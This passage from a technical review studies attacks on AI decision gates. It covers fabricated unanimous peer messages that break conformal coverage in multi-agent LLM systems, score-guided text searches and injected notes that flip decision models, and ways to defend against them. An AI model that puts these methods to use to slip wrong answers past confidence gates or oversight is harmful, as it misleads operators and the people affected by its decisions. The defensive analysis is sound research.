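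For the averaged system, the gate committed the attacker's answer on 12.1% of such questions, or about eight of what were typically 64 questions, out of a test set of 150 or so. The rate for single models ranged from 0.2% for Gemma to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but reached 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested. Hu and Su don't report how many questions that last percentage covers. Qwen2.5-32B was also the most confident model without peer messages, and its overall coverage fell to 63.0%.

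The messages mainly made the averaged system act less often. Its gate acted on 44.6% of questions without messages and on 9.2% with them. Like an underconfidence attack, the messages sent far more questions to a human. But 9.2% of 150 questions is about 14 actions, and about eight of those committed to the attacker's answer. An operator who saw the gate acting less often might conclude that it was working well, even though more than half of its remaining actions were wrong.

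These wrong actions occur on only about 5% of all questions. The original guarantee allows 10% of sets to miss the correct answer, so it would permit this many wrong actions even without an attack.

The result is also limited as evidence against the original gate, which was set up differently. Wang and colleagues calibrated on debated answers, used probabilities the models stated in words, and aimed for 95% coverage, whereas Hu and Su calibrated on solo answers, used token probabilities, and aimed for 90% in their main test. Raising the target to 95% lowered the rate for Hu and Su's averaged system from 12.1% to 1.9%. The original gate failed to flag 18.1% of unanimous errors even without an attacker. Because the two studies used different models, questions and denominators, these rates don't show how much an attacker would worsen the original gate.

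A different nonconformity score, adaptive prediction sets, appeared to stop the attack, but the gate rarely acted when using it. This score adds up the probabilities of the answers from most to least likely. It never produced a set containing only the attacker's answer. However, the sets contained nearly all four options on average, and the gate acted on only 4.5% of questions even without peer messages.

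### What the attacker would need in a deployed system

Hu and Su have not demonstrated the complete attack in a working multi-agent system. They note that agents in frameworks such as AutoGen read one another's intermediate outputs, so an agent with write access could insert false messages. Their experiments assume this insertion has already happened and use six fabricated speakers who all agree.

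An attacker who has taken over one agent may be unable to create that agreement. If the agent can speak only under its own name, honest agents will often contradict it, and the target will read mixed messages, which raised coverage in the experiments. To reproduce the attack, the attacker would have to forge the other agents' messages or control the channel that carries them.

Controlling only some of the agents may still help an attacker if the others stay silent. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, used the same kind of fabricated messages on models that judge whether content is safe. For harmless items that a model had first judged safe, they varied how many of six peers called the item unsafe while the rest abstained. One peer calling it unsafe raised the share of changed verdicts by about 12 percentage points, and with all six the share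 reached 96%.

Hu and Qu also show why consulting several models offers little protection when they all read the same messages. A panel of six models that decided by majority vote raised false alarms on 43.0% of harmless items when peers were silent, and on 100% when all the peers gave the wrong verdict. The vote could correct a mistake by one or two models, but the messages pushed most of the panel toward the same wrong verdict. Averaging the models' probabilities has the same weakness.

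When a message contradicted a model's verdict, models that had answered "safe" switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, while models that had answered "unsafe" switched to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. An attacker could therefore cause many false alarms in such a panel more easily than get harmful content past it.

### Evidence from newer models

No published replication seems to measure prediction-set coverage on models released in 2026. Several studies measure something related, how often newer models adopt a wrong answer from their peers, but a model can do this while the correct answer stays in its prediction set.

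Hu and Qu ran a small test on four OpenAI models, with about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. Wrong messages changed 12% to 58% of gpt-5.4-mini's verdicts, depending on the dataset, and 8% to 20% of those of the older gpt-4.1-mini, so the newer model was not more resistant. Yibo Hu also co-authored the coverage experiments, so this support is not fully independent.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in to their peers, compared with 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. The larger Qwen model gave in more often than the smaller one, but the two come from different generations, so size may not be the reason.

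Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity than the coverage experiments did. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step before answering. In the coverage experiments, the four main models had conformity rates from 16.2% to 75.8%. Differences in models, tasks and prompts could all contribute to the gap. If the lower rates are more typical, many systems may lose well under 16 points of coverage, especially where models reason before they answer.

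An attacker can also choose how to present the peers. Soffer and colleagues found that conformity rose to 17.4% when the prompt described the peers as AI assistants like the model itself, and to 19.6% when it described them as safety-aligned. It fell to 4.2% when the prompt assigned the peers to a different, meaningless colour group. Adding one peer that gave the correct answer did not reliably reduce conformity, which rose to 21.4% when that peer belonged to a different group from both the model and the majority. An attacker who writes the messages may also be able to write these labels, unless the system verifies each agent's identity.

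## Which repairs work against peer messages, and what each requires the defender to know

Hu and Su tested their fabricated peer messages against the main statistical corrections for new data that differ from the calibration data. The corrections that use no information about the attack either left coverage too low or enlarged the prediction sets until the gate rarely acted. Calibrating on answers that the models gave after reading such messages restored coverage, but Hu and Su argue that a real defender usually couldn't use this repair.

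### Reweighting the calibration questions

One standard correction, mentioned earlier, weights each calibration question by w(x), the ratio between how common it is in use and how common it was in calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the exact threshold. For a new question x, it is the smallest score t for which

Σ_{i: s_i ≤ t} w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

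In the nine-score example, suppose the three highest scores belong to a hard type of question whose ratio is three times that of the others. For a new hard question, the weights add up to 18, with 6 from the other six scores, 9 from the three hard ones and 3 from the new question. The scores up to 0.58 carry 12/18 of the weight, or 67%, and those up to 0.83 carry 15/18, or 83%. The threshold for 80% coverage therefore rises from 0.58 to 0.83.

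The correction works well when the operator knows the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, after changing the mix of test cases in a known way. With a 90% target, ordinary prediction intervals covered 82.2% of the new cases and weighted ones covered 90.8%.

Peer messages don't change how common each question is, so w(x) = 1 for every question and the formula gives the ordinary threshold. Hu and Su found the same coverage with and without weighting, even when they assumed the defender knew which questions the attacker would choose.

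One could instead count the messages as part of the input but, as explained earlier, there is no fixed ratio to estimate if the attacker can rewrite the messages. The method also requires that any input that can occur in use could have occurred in calibration. If the operator calibrated on solo answers, no calibration input contained a message, so the ratio doesn't exist even if the attacker never changes the script.

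Adding a few messages to the calibration data makes the ratio defined, but the examples with messages get very large weights. Suppose unanimous messages accompany 20 of 1,000 calibration questions but half of the questions in use. Each of the 20 then has a weight of 25, and each of the others about 0.51. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 78 questions instead of 1,000. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a similar loss for guarantees that scale with the largest weight. In one of its examples that weight is about 21, so such guarantees are only as strong as they would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller.

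Operators can also choose the weights in advance, without estimating a ratio. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gave older data less weight when predicting electricity transfers between two Australian states, which raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% against a 90% target. This helps because recent data usually resemble the next case more than older data do. But none of the answers a model gave alone especially resembles an answer it gives under pressure from peers, so the operator has no reason to give any of them more weight.

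### A separate threshold for each model

Another standard correction sets a separate threshold for each group of examples. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a general version, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, which assigns every example to a category and compares it only with calibration examples in the same one. For a candidate answer y, the operator computes

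p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores in y's category that are at least as high as y's score) / (1 + number of calibration scores in that category)

and keeps y if p(y) is greater than α. If the examples are exchangeable, the error rate is at most α within each category.

Hu and Su treated each model as a separate category with its own threshold. Each threshold in the table is the lowest probability an answer needs to enter the set. The shared threshold was 0.0004.

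| Model | Own threshold | Coverage with messages, shared threshold | Coverage with messages, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0005 | 90.6% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00003 | 68.4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 99.3% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 37.5% | 61% |

Using a separate threshold for each model helped Qwen but also showed that Llama's apparent immunity came from the shared threshold. The other three models each gave 12% to 21% of the correct answers a probability below 0.001, which pushed the shared threshold far below what Llama's own scores required.

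Sorting the answers by model requires no information about the attack, but three of the four models still fell well short of 90% coverage. Vovk's guarantee doesn't apply because each model gave its calibration answers alone and its new answers after reading peer messages, and sorting by model doesn't remove that difference.

### Higher targets and larger sets

Raising the coverage target also requires no knowledge of the attack. Hu and Su measured how much this helped the most vulnerable questions, whose correct answers were only just inside the prediction sets before the attack. Messages left coverage on this group 42.6 points below a 90% target and 21.3 points below a 95% target. They say this closes half the gap, but the group contains different questions at each target, and the second shortfall is measured against a higher target.

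For single models with their own thresholds, the 95% target raised average coverage under attack to about 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral. But the operator could not have known from the method that 95% would be high enough, and more persuasive messages might require 98%.

Adaptive prediction sets seemed to resist the attack only because they contained nearly every option. The method adds answers until their total probability reaches a threshold, which was 0.9997 in Hu and Su's data. If a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the first three total only 0.90, so the set must include all four. Peer messages therefore changed coverage on the vulnerable group by only −3 to +6 points.

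### Calibrating with the messages present

Calibrating on answers given under the same unanimous wrong messages restored the target coverage directly, because it made the calibration and test scores exchangeable again. For the system that averages four models, coverage returned to 90.0%. On the vulnerable tenth of questions, it rose from 47.4% to 83.9%, which is still below target because the guarantee applies only to average coverage across all questions.

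The probability an answer needs to enter the set fell from 0.103 to 0.009. An answer distribution of 0.97, 0.02, 0.006 and 0.004 used to produce a set of one answer, and now produces a set of two that goes to a human. Hu and Su report that the gate acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without an attack. They conclude that the repair works by giving up the autonomy the gate was meant to provide.

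That comparison combines the effect of the messages, which alone reduced the rate of action from 44.6% to 9.2%, with the effect of the repair, which reduced it further to 3.6%. The following table compares three versions of the system, all with wrong messages on every question. The last column covers questions on which the messages changed the system's top answer from right to wrong.

| Calibration | Average set size, out of four | Questions on which the gate acts | Gate commits the attacker's answer |
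|---|---|---|---|
| Solo answers, 90% target | 2.44 | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| Solo answers, 95% target | 3.31 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Answers with messages, 90% target | 3.1 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

The last two rows are similar. The sets with a 95% target are slightly larger than those calibrated with messages, so they probably also cover at least 90% of the correct answers on average. An operator could have reached a similar result by raising the target. But calibrating with messages shows how far to raise it, and guarantees coverage for messages of that kind.

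### Whether the defender must know which questions are attacked

Hu and Su argue that this repair is rarely available. A threshold calibrated with messages is right for questions that come with them, so the defender has to know in advance which questions the attacker will choose. A defender who knew that would already have detected the attack and could drop those questions.

The objections below are our own, and nobody seems to have tested them experimentally. The argument is sound for a defender who wants one threshold for clean questions and another for attacked ones, but it doesn't apply to one who uses the lower probability threshold for every question. That defender needs to know what kind of messages the attacker can send, but not which questions will receive them. Hu and Su partly allow for this, since they accept the repair when the defender can "anticipate or label" the attack, and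 they list calibration on synthetic peer messages as an idea worth testing.

The threshold has to account for an attacker who sends messages on only some questions. Wrong messages occasionally add the correct answer to a prediction set that would have missed it, and a careful attacker would skip those questions. The operator can therefore score each calibration question with and without messages and keep the higher nonconformity score.

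In the nine-score example, suppose messages change the scores from 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.36, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.83 to 0.10, 0.31, 0.22, 0.64, 0.45, 0.71, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.80. Every score rises except the last. The defender takes the higher score from each pair. The eighth-lowest of these is 0.79, so the set keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.21, down from 0.42. Coverage is at least 80% whichever questions the attacker chooses.

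More generally, let A be the set of messages the attacker might send, including no message at all. The operator records

max over a in A of s(x_i, y_i, a)

for each calibration question and takes the usual rank from the resulting list. As with the verified image classifiers described earlier, this guarantees 1 − α coverage against every message in A if the questions are exchangeable.

Calibrating on a random mixture of clean and attacked questions would be a weaker repair, because the coverage guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps to the same mixture, as with the random attacks on images discussed earlier.

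The drawback is that the threshold also applies to clean questions. Hu and Su's 3.6% is for a system in which every question comes with wrong messages, and they don't report how often the gate would act on clean questions at that threshold. That rate can't exceed the original 44.6%, but a defender would need the actual figure to decide whether the repair is worth using.

### When the attacker writes something new

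An attacker who learns how the operator calibrated the threshold can send messages outside A. Hu and Su drew their messages from ten short templates, such as a name followed by "My guess is" and an option. Soffer and colleagues also showed their models a bare list of participants and answers. Neither test covers an attacker who adds a false calculation, invents a reference or argues for several paragraphs. Nobody can list every possible free-text message, so a threshold calibrated on templates is a legitimate repair only against attackers limited to messages like those templates.

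The operator can impose such a limit by restricting what the agents exchange. Suppose the software passes on only a count of how many of six peers chose each of four options, which allows 84 possible counts. The operator can run each calibration question once with each count and once without any, and keep the highest score for the correct answer. An attacker who controls the peers cannot produce any other count, so the coverage guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the threshold and picks the worst count for every question.

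This takes 85,000 model runs for 1,000 calibration questions, all before deployment. The sets could be very large, because a single harmful count is enough to raise a question's score. The agents also lose the reasoning summaries that models exchanged in Wang and colleagues' debates, and a bare count can't show a model where its own calculation went wrong.

### Using visible disagreement

The operator can see the messages, even without knowing who wrote them. The operator can also easily record each model's answer before the exchange and check whether its peers all agree with it, all disagree, or are split. Disagreement doesn't prove an attack, since honest peers may have noticed a mistake. Dropping every question with unanimous disagreement would discard the cases where the exchange could help most, and would let an attacker block any question.

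A less drastic option is Mondrian calibration, with a lower probability threshold for questions on which all peers contradict the model. Honest debates alone are not enough to set that threshold. When honest peers all contradict a model, they may well be right, and their messages then raise the correct answer's score, whereas fabricated messages lower it. The calibration data for this group therefore need to include wrong messages written for the purpose.

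An attacker would respond by moving questions into a group with a stricter threshold. One dissenting peer is enough to make the peers look split. The dissent might weaken the attack, since Hu and Su's mixed messages raised coverage, but Soffer and colleagues found that one correct peer did not reliably reduce conformity. Alternatively, the attacker can have all the peers agree with the model when its answer is wrong. The correct answer may then fall out of the set without any visible disagreement.

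Vovk's guarantee assumes that each example's category is fixed, but here the attacker can choose it. The operator can still get an overall guarantee by dividing the permitted error among the groups. For 90% coverage with three groups, each group's threshold should allow an error rate of at most 3.3% when the operator applies the worst messages of that type to all the calibration questions. The chance that a question would fail in at least one group is then at most 10%, so the guarantee holds whichever group the attacker picks. But each group now needs about 96.7% coverage, so the advantage over a single threshold may be small.

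### Using only the answers given alone

A more reliable option is to record every model's answer before the exchange and have the gate use only those answers. Messages can't alter the resulting scores, so the original coverage guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes. The operator doesn't need to know anything about the attack, but does need assurance that the first answers were independent. Li's intrusion detector used the same principle when it ignored every feature an attacker could change.

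Averaging independent answers would keep some of the advantage of using several models, but would lose the corrections they make after reading each other's arguments. Wang and colleagues found that debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than a majority vote without debate, with accuracy between 66.7% and 94.2% depending on the subject.

Debate could still serve as a veto. The gate would act only if the solo prediction set contains a single answer and the models still prefer that answer after the exchange. It could then act wrongly only when the solo set misses the correct answer, which happens on at most 10% of questions regardless of the messages. Honest peers can prevent some of these errors. An attacker can block correct actions and send those questions to a human, but can't make the gate act where it would not have acted without the debate. In Hu and Su's averaged system,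 the gate would act automatically on at most 44.6% of questions.

This protection fails if the attacker controls one of the models that supply the solo answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if each model's probabilities change by at most ε_i, their weighted average changes by at most Σ w_i ε_i. One compromised model among N equally weighted ones can therefore lower the correct answer's average probability by up to 1/N. With four models that is 0.25, more than the 0.103 an answer needed to enter the set in Hu and Su's system, so a correction for the worst case would include every answer. At that threshold, an operator would need at least ten models for the correction to exclude any answer.

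### What no repair can guarantee

Even a valid repair protects only average coverage, and the attacker can concentrate on a small group of questions. Vovk shows that guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual question is impractical without assumptions about the data. If questions practically never repeat exactly, any method with such a guarantee must include at least 90% of the possible answers on average, or 3.6 out of four.

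*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the weaker requirement of 1 − α coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the data. An operator can meet it by setting the overall error rate to αδ, because even if all the errors fall within a subgroup of size δ, they make up at most a share α of it. For 90% coverage in every subgroup containing at least a tenth of the questions, the overall target has to be 99%.

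Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in general. For regression, let L(p) be the shortest average length of intervals that cover a share p of cases, for someone who knows the true distribution. If no exact input has a positive probability, any method that protects all subgroups of size δ has an average length of at least

min over c in [0, 1] of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

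At c = 1, this is the length needed for 1 − αδ coverage. Smaller values of c correspond to methods that sometimes return an empty set and make the other intervals longer.

This limit restricts the possible repairs. The attacker can choose a subgroup after the operator has fixed the threshold, so protecting whichever tenth the attacker picks requires a 99% target on scores that already include the worst messages. In Hu and Su's data, a 99% target put nearly every option in every set even when they calibrated on solo answers. The limit doesn't explain why the peer-message attack succeeded, because, as Hu and Su point out, coverage on the vulnerable tenth was 87.3% before the messages arrived.

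The operator can improve coverage further for a few groups named in advance. Vovk's categories may depend on the candidate answer as well as the question, so one category could contain all answers that received a low probability when the model worked alone. Calibrating that category with messages would raise the vulnerable group's coverage to 90% instead of 83.9%, as long as the attacker used the expected messages. However, most wrong answers also have low solo probabilities, so the same generous threshold would admit more of them and make the prediction sets larger.

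Fixed weights can't avoid the need for an assumption about the messages either. The bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* on the loss of coverage is

Σ_i v_i · d_i,

where d_i is the total-variation distance for calibration question i and v_i is that question's share of the total weight. The new question holds the remaining share. If all the calibration answers are solo answers and the new one is under attack, every distance has the same value d, so the bound is d times the calibration questions' combined share. With a 90% target, that share can't fall below 90% without forcing every answer into the set. Reweighting can thus reduce the bound by at most a tenth, and the measured loss of 16.1 points shows that d was at least 0.161 in Hu and Su's main experiment.

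The four statisticians also state that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that bears no resemblance to the earlier data. With peer messages, the defender must assume that something limits what the messages can contain or whether they can affect the score.

### Ranking models by how often they switch

Operators can also choose a model that peer messages affect less. Hu and Su propose a stress test in which each candidate model answers questions alone, then answers them again with peer messages that all give the same wrong answer. They call the rate at which the model abandons its own answer the answer-flip rate. To run the test, the defender needs labelled questions and the ability to write messages, but no information about a particular attack.

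Spearman's rank correlation was used to compare how often each model switched with its coverage under attack, for two sets of six models. A value of −1 would mean that models that switched more often always had lower coverage.

| Measure | Two question sets | Seven types of task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-flip rate | −0.89 | −0.71 |
| Average fall in the correct answer's probability (size) | −0.89 | −0.49 |
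| Average probability of the correct answer without messages | −0.20 | +0.37 |
| Accuracy without messages | −0.20 | +0.37 |

The last two measures lack the strong positive correlation they would need to be useful, so an operator can't identify the resistant models without applying some pressure. But with only six models, correlations as strong as those for the flip rate would arise by chance about 2% and 7% of the time.

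The flip rate on one type of task also helped predict coverage on another. The median correlation was −0.49 over 42 pairs of tasks, with 35 in the expected direction. Hu and Su report a very small p-value for this result, but their test treats the pairs as independent. All 42 use the same six models, three of which are different sizes of Qwen, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

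Hu and Su offer the test as a way to rank models and reject a cutoff below which a model would count as safe. They note that with six models, a division into two groups would match coverage by chance about a third of the time. Models with similar flip rates can also differ in coverage. Two small Qwen models flipped on 33% and 31% of questions, but their coverage differed by about 8 points even when each had its own threshold.

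Gemma's results show why a cutoff would be risky. It switched least often of the four main models and kept its average coverage at 90%, yet coverage on its most vulnerable tenth of questions fell to 70.6%. Mistral switched almost twice as often, but its coverage on the corresponding group was 76.3%. A ranking based on one set of messages may also change when an attacker writes better ones. Where peers can influence the model, Hu and Su recommend that operators also stop the gate from acting on single-member sets, which ends all automatic action in those systems.

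## Systems that show their scores to the people they judge

In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, was revealing its scores. It wrote them into the message headers, technical lines that most mail programs hide. A sender who got a scored message back could read the scores there.

According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers then sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a neural network to predict one of them. This score usually lay between 1 and 999, with higher values for safer messages. They studied their copy to learn which words influenced the score, then wrote malicious emails that scored better on the real filter. Pearce and Landers released the code from their conference talk as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). The National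 Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official US record, lists versions of the filter up to 8 September 2019 as affected.

According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the attack relied on messages to addresses that didn't exist. If a customer's mail server returned such a message, the scores came back with it. Proofpoint disputed how much the attack mattered, though it did not deny that the researchers had copied the score. It said the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam or at all to detect malware. It also said most customers used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, counting a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity.

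According to all these accounts, the filter exposed its scores and outsiders could copy one of them. The accounts differ on whether the attack defeated the filter. MITRE ATLAS calls the result a bypass, but if Proofpoint is right about the score's role, a better score would not by itself get an email delivered. None of the records gives the number of malicious emails that reached an inbox.

Proofpoint's remedies were changes that customers could make. It recommended rejecting messages to invalid addresses before they reached a server that would return them. Customers could also stop adding the header, though other software could then no longer read the scores. Proofpoint said this would not make the filter less effective.

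### Decision models that return a probability for every answer

In the peer-message experiments, the attacker used reported confidence only to choose which questions to attack. Pearce and Landers used scores to improve the attack itself. Decision models, a new class of language models, can give attackers much more of this feedback. They pick one answer from a fixed list and return a probability for every answer on it.

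Operators use these probabilities to automate high-confidence decisions. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the documentation of Jev, the best-known decision model. In that example, a bank automatically approves a transfer when confidence is above 0.9 and defers it when confidence is below 0.5. The person affected by a decision often writes part of the evidence, such as a complaint, a contract clause or a note on an insurance claim.

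In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can add text to one evidence field but can't change the original text, the question, the permitted answers or any other field. After each query, the attacker sees the chosen answer and the probabilities, rounded to two or four decimal places. Each query costs money. The attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as sending a complaint to a department where it will stall. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor owned by Anaconda, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such systems need protection.

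The experiment tested seven models on 240 records from 16 tasks, including sorting complaints and classifying contract clauses. Each wrong answer on each record was a separate target, which gave 990 targets. For each target, a program used the model's reported probabilities to search for text that would produce that answer, with a limit of 256 queries. The table includes only records that the model answered correctly without an attack.

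| Model | Accuracy without attack | Success with fixed text, one query | Success with search | Records on which every wrong answer was reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
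| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The median successful search took between 17 and 72 queries, depending on the model, and each success cost at most about two cents. A model's accuracy did not reliably predict its resistance to the attack. The models clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate, but the attack's success rate was 19 percentage points higher on gpt-6-luna.

The last column depends partly on how many answers a record allows, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Among records with at least five possible wrong answers, the attacker could reach all of them on 66 of 103 records for gpt-6-luna and on 1 of 105 for Jev 1.13.

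Besides using the scores, the search made more queries and tailored its text to each record, so the gap between fixed text and search doesn't isolate the value of seeing the scores. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require a search with the same budget but access to only the chosen answer.

Independent work supports the main finding but not a particular success rate. Hu and colleagues, who work at universities and a state research institute, changed 46.3% of Jev 1.13's correct decisions to wrong ones. Repeating the same requests without an attack gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The 46.3% figure combines twelve kinds of attack, some of which also edit the permitted answers, and for many of them any wrong answer counts as a success. Of the 862 reference answers, 586 were originally Jev's stable answers, which other models then checked. Birur and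 colleagues cite earlier attacks on Jev with success rates from 1.8% to 73%, so the success rate depends heavily on the tasks and on what the attacker may write.

### How many wrong answers pass the gate

A wrong answer with low confidence still goes to a human. Birur and colleagues therefore define threshold exposure, which measures how often an attack replaces one confident answer with another. For a threshold τ, it is

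(targets with confidence of at least τ both before the attack and in the attacker's answer) / (targets with confidence of at least τ before the attack).

Suppose that before an attack, a model is confident enough to act on 100 targets. The attacker gets the desired answer on 40 of them, but only five of those answers reach the confidence threshold for acting. Threshold exposure is then 5%, and the other 35 successful attacks go to a reviewer.

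At a threshold of 0.85, exposure was between 0.3% and 4.9% for the two Jev versions, strands-2B and clef. It was about 20% for decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly 90% for GLiNER2.5. The gate therefore stopped most successful attacks on the first four models and far fewer on the other three. On gpt-6-luna, decisions where the top answer had a large lead over the next were almost as easy to change as close ones.

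Hu and colleagues measured the effect of a higher threshold for Jev 1.13, starting from questions it had answered correctly and confidently. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Threshold | Attacked answers that pass | Wrong share of those that pass | Attacked requests ending in a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.99 | 37.7% | 7.9% | 3.0% |

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the gate-bypass rate, with a threshold of 0.7. An attack counts as a bypass only if it leads to a less severe action, such as approving something the system had blocked. This excludes confident mistakes that don't help someone trying to get harmful content through.

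Low exposure in these tests doesn't show that the gate would stop an attacker who aims to pass it. Birur and colleagues' search stopped soon after the desired answer became the most probable, but someone attacking a gate would have a reason to keep searching for higher confidence. If only two answers have any probability, the search could stop at a split of 0.55 to 0.45, which a gate at 0.85 would escalate. On the four more resistant models, the median confidence of the attacker's answers was between 0.61 and 0.75.

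Attacks that fail to change the answer can still work as underconfidence attacks. Depending on the model, they lowered confidence below 0.85 for 66% to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted. A higher threshold would send even more decisions to review.

Some attackers may want the system to give no answer. Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that the security company ESET found malware containing text apparently meant to make AI analysis tools refuse to continue. No successful bypass has been publicly identified. An operator should treat such a refusal as an unfinished analysis rather than a finding that the file is clean.

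### Hiding or rounding the scores

The simplest response is to show the person under review only the decision. The gate can still use exact probabilities internally, much as Proofpoint's customers could drop the score header and keep the filter.

Rounding the scores reduces what an attacker learns from each query but doesn't eliminate it. With three possible answers, probabilities that add up to 1 can take 5,151 combinations at two decimal places and 66 at one, while showing only the chosen answer leaves three possible outputs. Suppose the attacker's text lowers the leading answer from 0.93 to 0.71 while the attacker's preferred answer stays at 0.00. The attacker can see that the text is having an effect, and could still see it if the system reported 0.9 and 0.7.

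Birur and colleagues have some evidence on what happens when this feedback is weak. They looked separately at targets that began with a probability below 0.01 while another answer had at least 0.99. The success rate on these targets was 26% for Jev 1.13, compared with 62% on the rest, and 11% for strands-2B, compared with 60%. For gpt-6-luna, the two rates were nearly the same.

Rounding can't explain all of this difference. The model was also most certain on these records, so they may have been harder to change regardless of what the attacker could see. Strands-2B reported four decimal places and still had the largest drop.

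A closer test of hiding scores is an attack on gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface that returned no probabilities. The researchers asked for each answer nine times and used the frequencies to estimate the probabilities. The success rate fell from 88.2% to 76.5%, and to 59.9% when the model reasoned at length before answering. The cost per success rose about sevenfold without reasoning and ninefold with it, even though the chat figures excluded the cost of the model's output.

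The two interfaces also differed in their prompts and calibration, so hiding the probabilities may account for only part of the change. Sampling works only if the answers to identical queries vary. A system that always gave the same answer to identical queries would reveal less, but nobody seems to have run the same attack on one.

Hiding scores in one product also works only if the attacker can't see them elsewhere. An attacker could open an account with the company that supplies the model, or run the model at home if its weights are public, as they are for several of the seven models. The attacker would have to guess the operator's question and permitted answers, but these are often easy to guess from the decisions.

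An attacker can also practise on a different system. Texts that Hu and colleagues had developed against Jev changed 34.0% to 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight other models without any further search. However, texts developed for gpt-6-luna's decision interface succeeded only 28.0% of the time through its chat interface. Hiding scores therefore makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still use what they learn from similar models.

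Even the timing of a decision can reveal to an applicant whether the score reached the threshold, if the system answers confident cases in seconds and a human takes two days over the rest. An operator could prevent this by delaying every answer by two days, but would lose much of the benefit of automation.

### Limiting the number of queries

A limit on queries reduces how much an attacker can learn, but it has to be low. Birur and colleagues note that sixty queries spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic. A limit of 18 would have stopped between 52% and 79% of the successful searches on six of their seven models, though an attacker who knew the limit might use a different method.

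Hu and colleagues compared a single attempt with a full search on 465 combinations of question and attack method. The single attempt changed 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions, and the full search changed 43.2%. Attacks that ended within 24 queries accounted for 29.0%. Query limits help much more against attacks that alter individual characters, which needed a median of 578 queries to succeed.

To limit each person's queries, the operator also has to know which queries come from the same person. As with limits on calibration data from each contributor, an attacker can get around the limit by opening extra accounts unless the operator verifies identities. It is easier to verify the identities of loan applicants than of email senders. But a limit on applications doesn't stop an attacker from sending practice queries through another account with the model's supplier, or to a copy of the model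 on their own computer.

Pearce and Landers needed many messages to train their copy of Proofpoint's filter, but could then test new wording on the copy without contacting the filter itself. Proofpoint argued that this would be difficult in practice because it updated its spam rules every five minutes, which would make a copy go out of date.

Updates may help less if the attacker can query the new version. Without an attack, both Jev versions answered the same 981 targets correctly. The search against version 1.13 succeeded on 358 of these. A new search against version 1.14 succeeded on 251 of those 358 and failed on the other 107, but it also succeeded on 57 targets where the search against version 1.13 had failed.

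In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a short text by hand, without querying any model, and added it to news articles. The text made three commercially served models, including gpt-6-luna, choose the attacker's topic on 99% to 100% of articles. Even a limit of one query would not have stopped this attack. The models had not been told to ignore commands inside the articles, so a more careful setup might resist the attack better.

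### Testing the gate on attacked records

To test the gate under attack, the operator attacks labelled records, measures how many wrong answers pass, and then decides whether any threshold is acceptable. The test does not reduce what the attacker knows.

Yao and colleagues show why clean records are not enough. They used 100 ordinary news articles to set a gate's threshold so that at most 5% of them would trigger an alarm, then tested it on 200 others. One attack added a note stating a wrong topic. The other added the handwritten text described above, which also claimed the label was certain.

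| Model | Articles changed by the plain note | Changes the gate missed | Articles changed by the note claiming certainty | Changes the gate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

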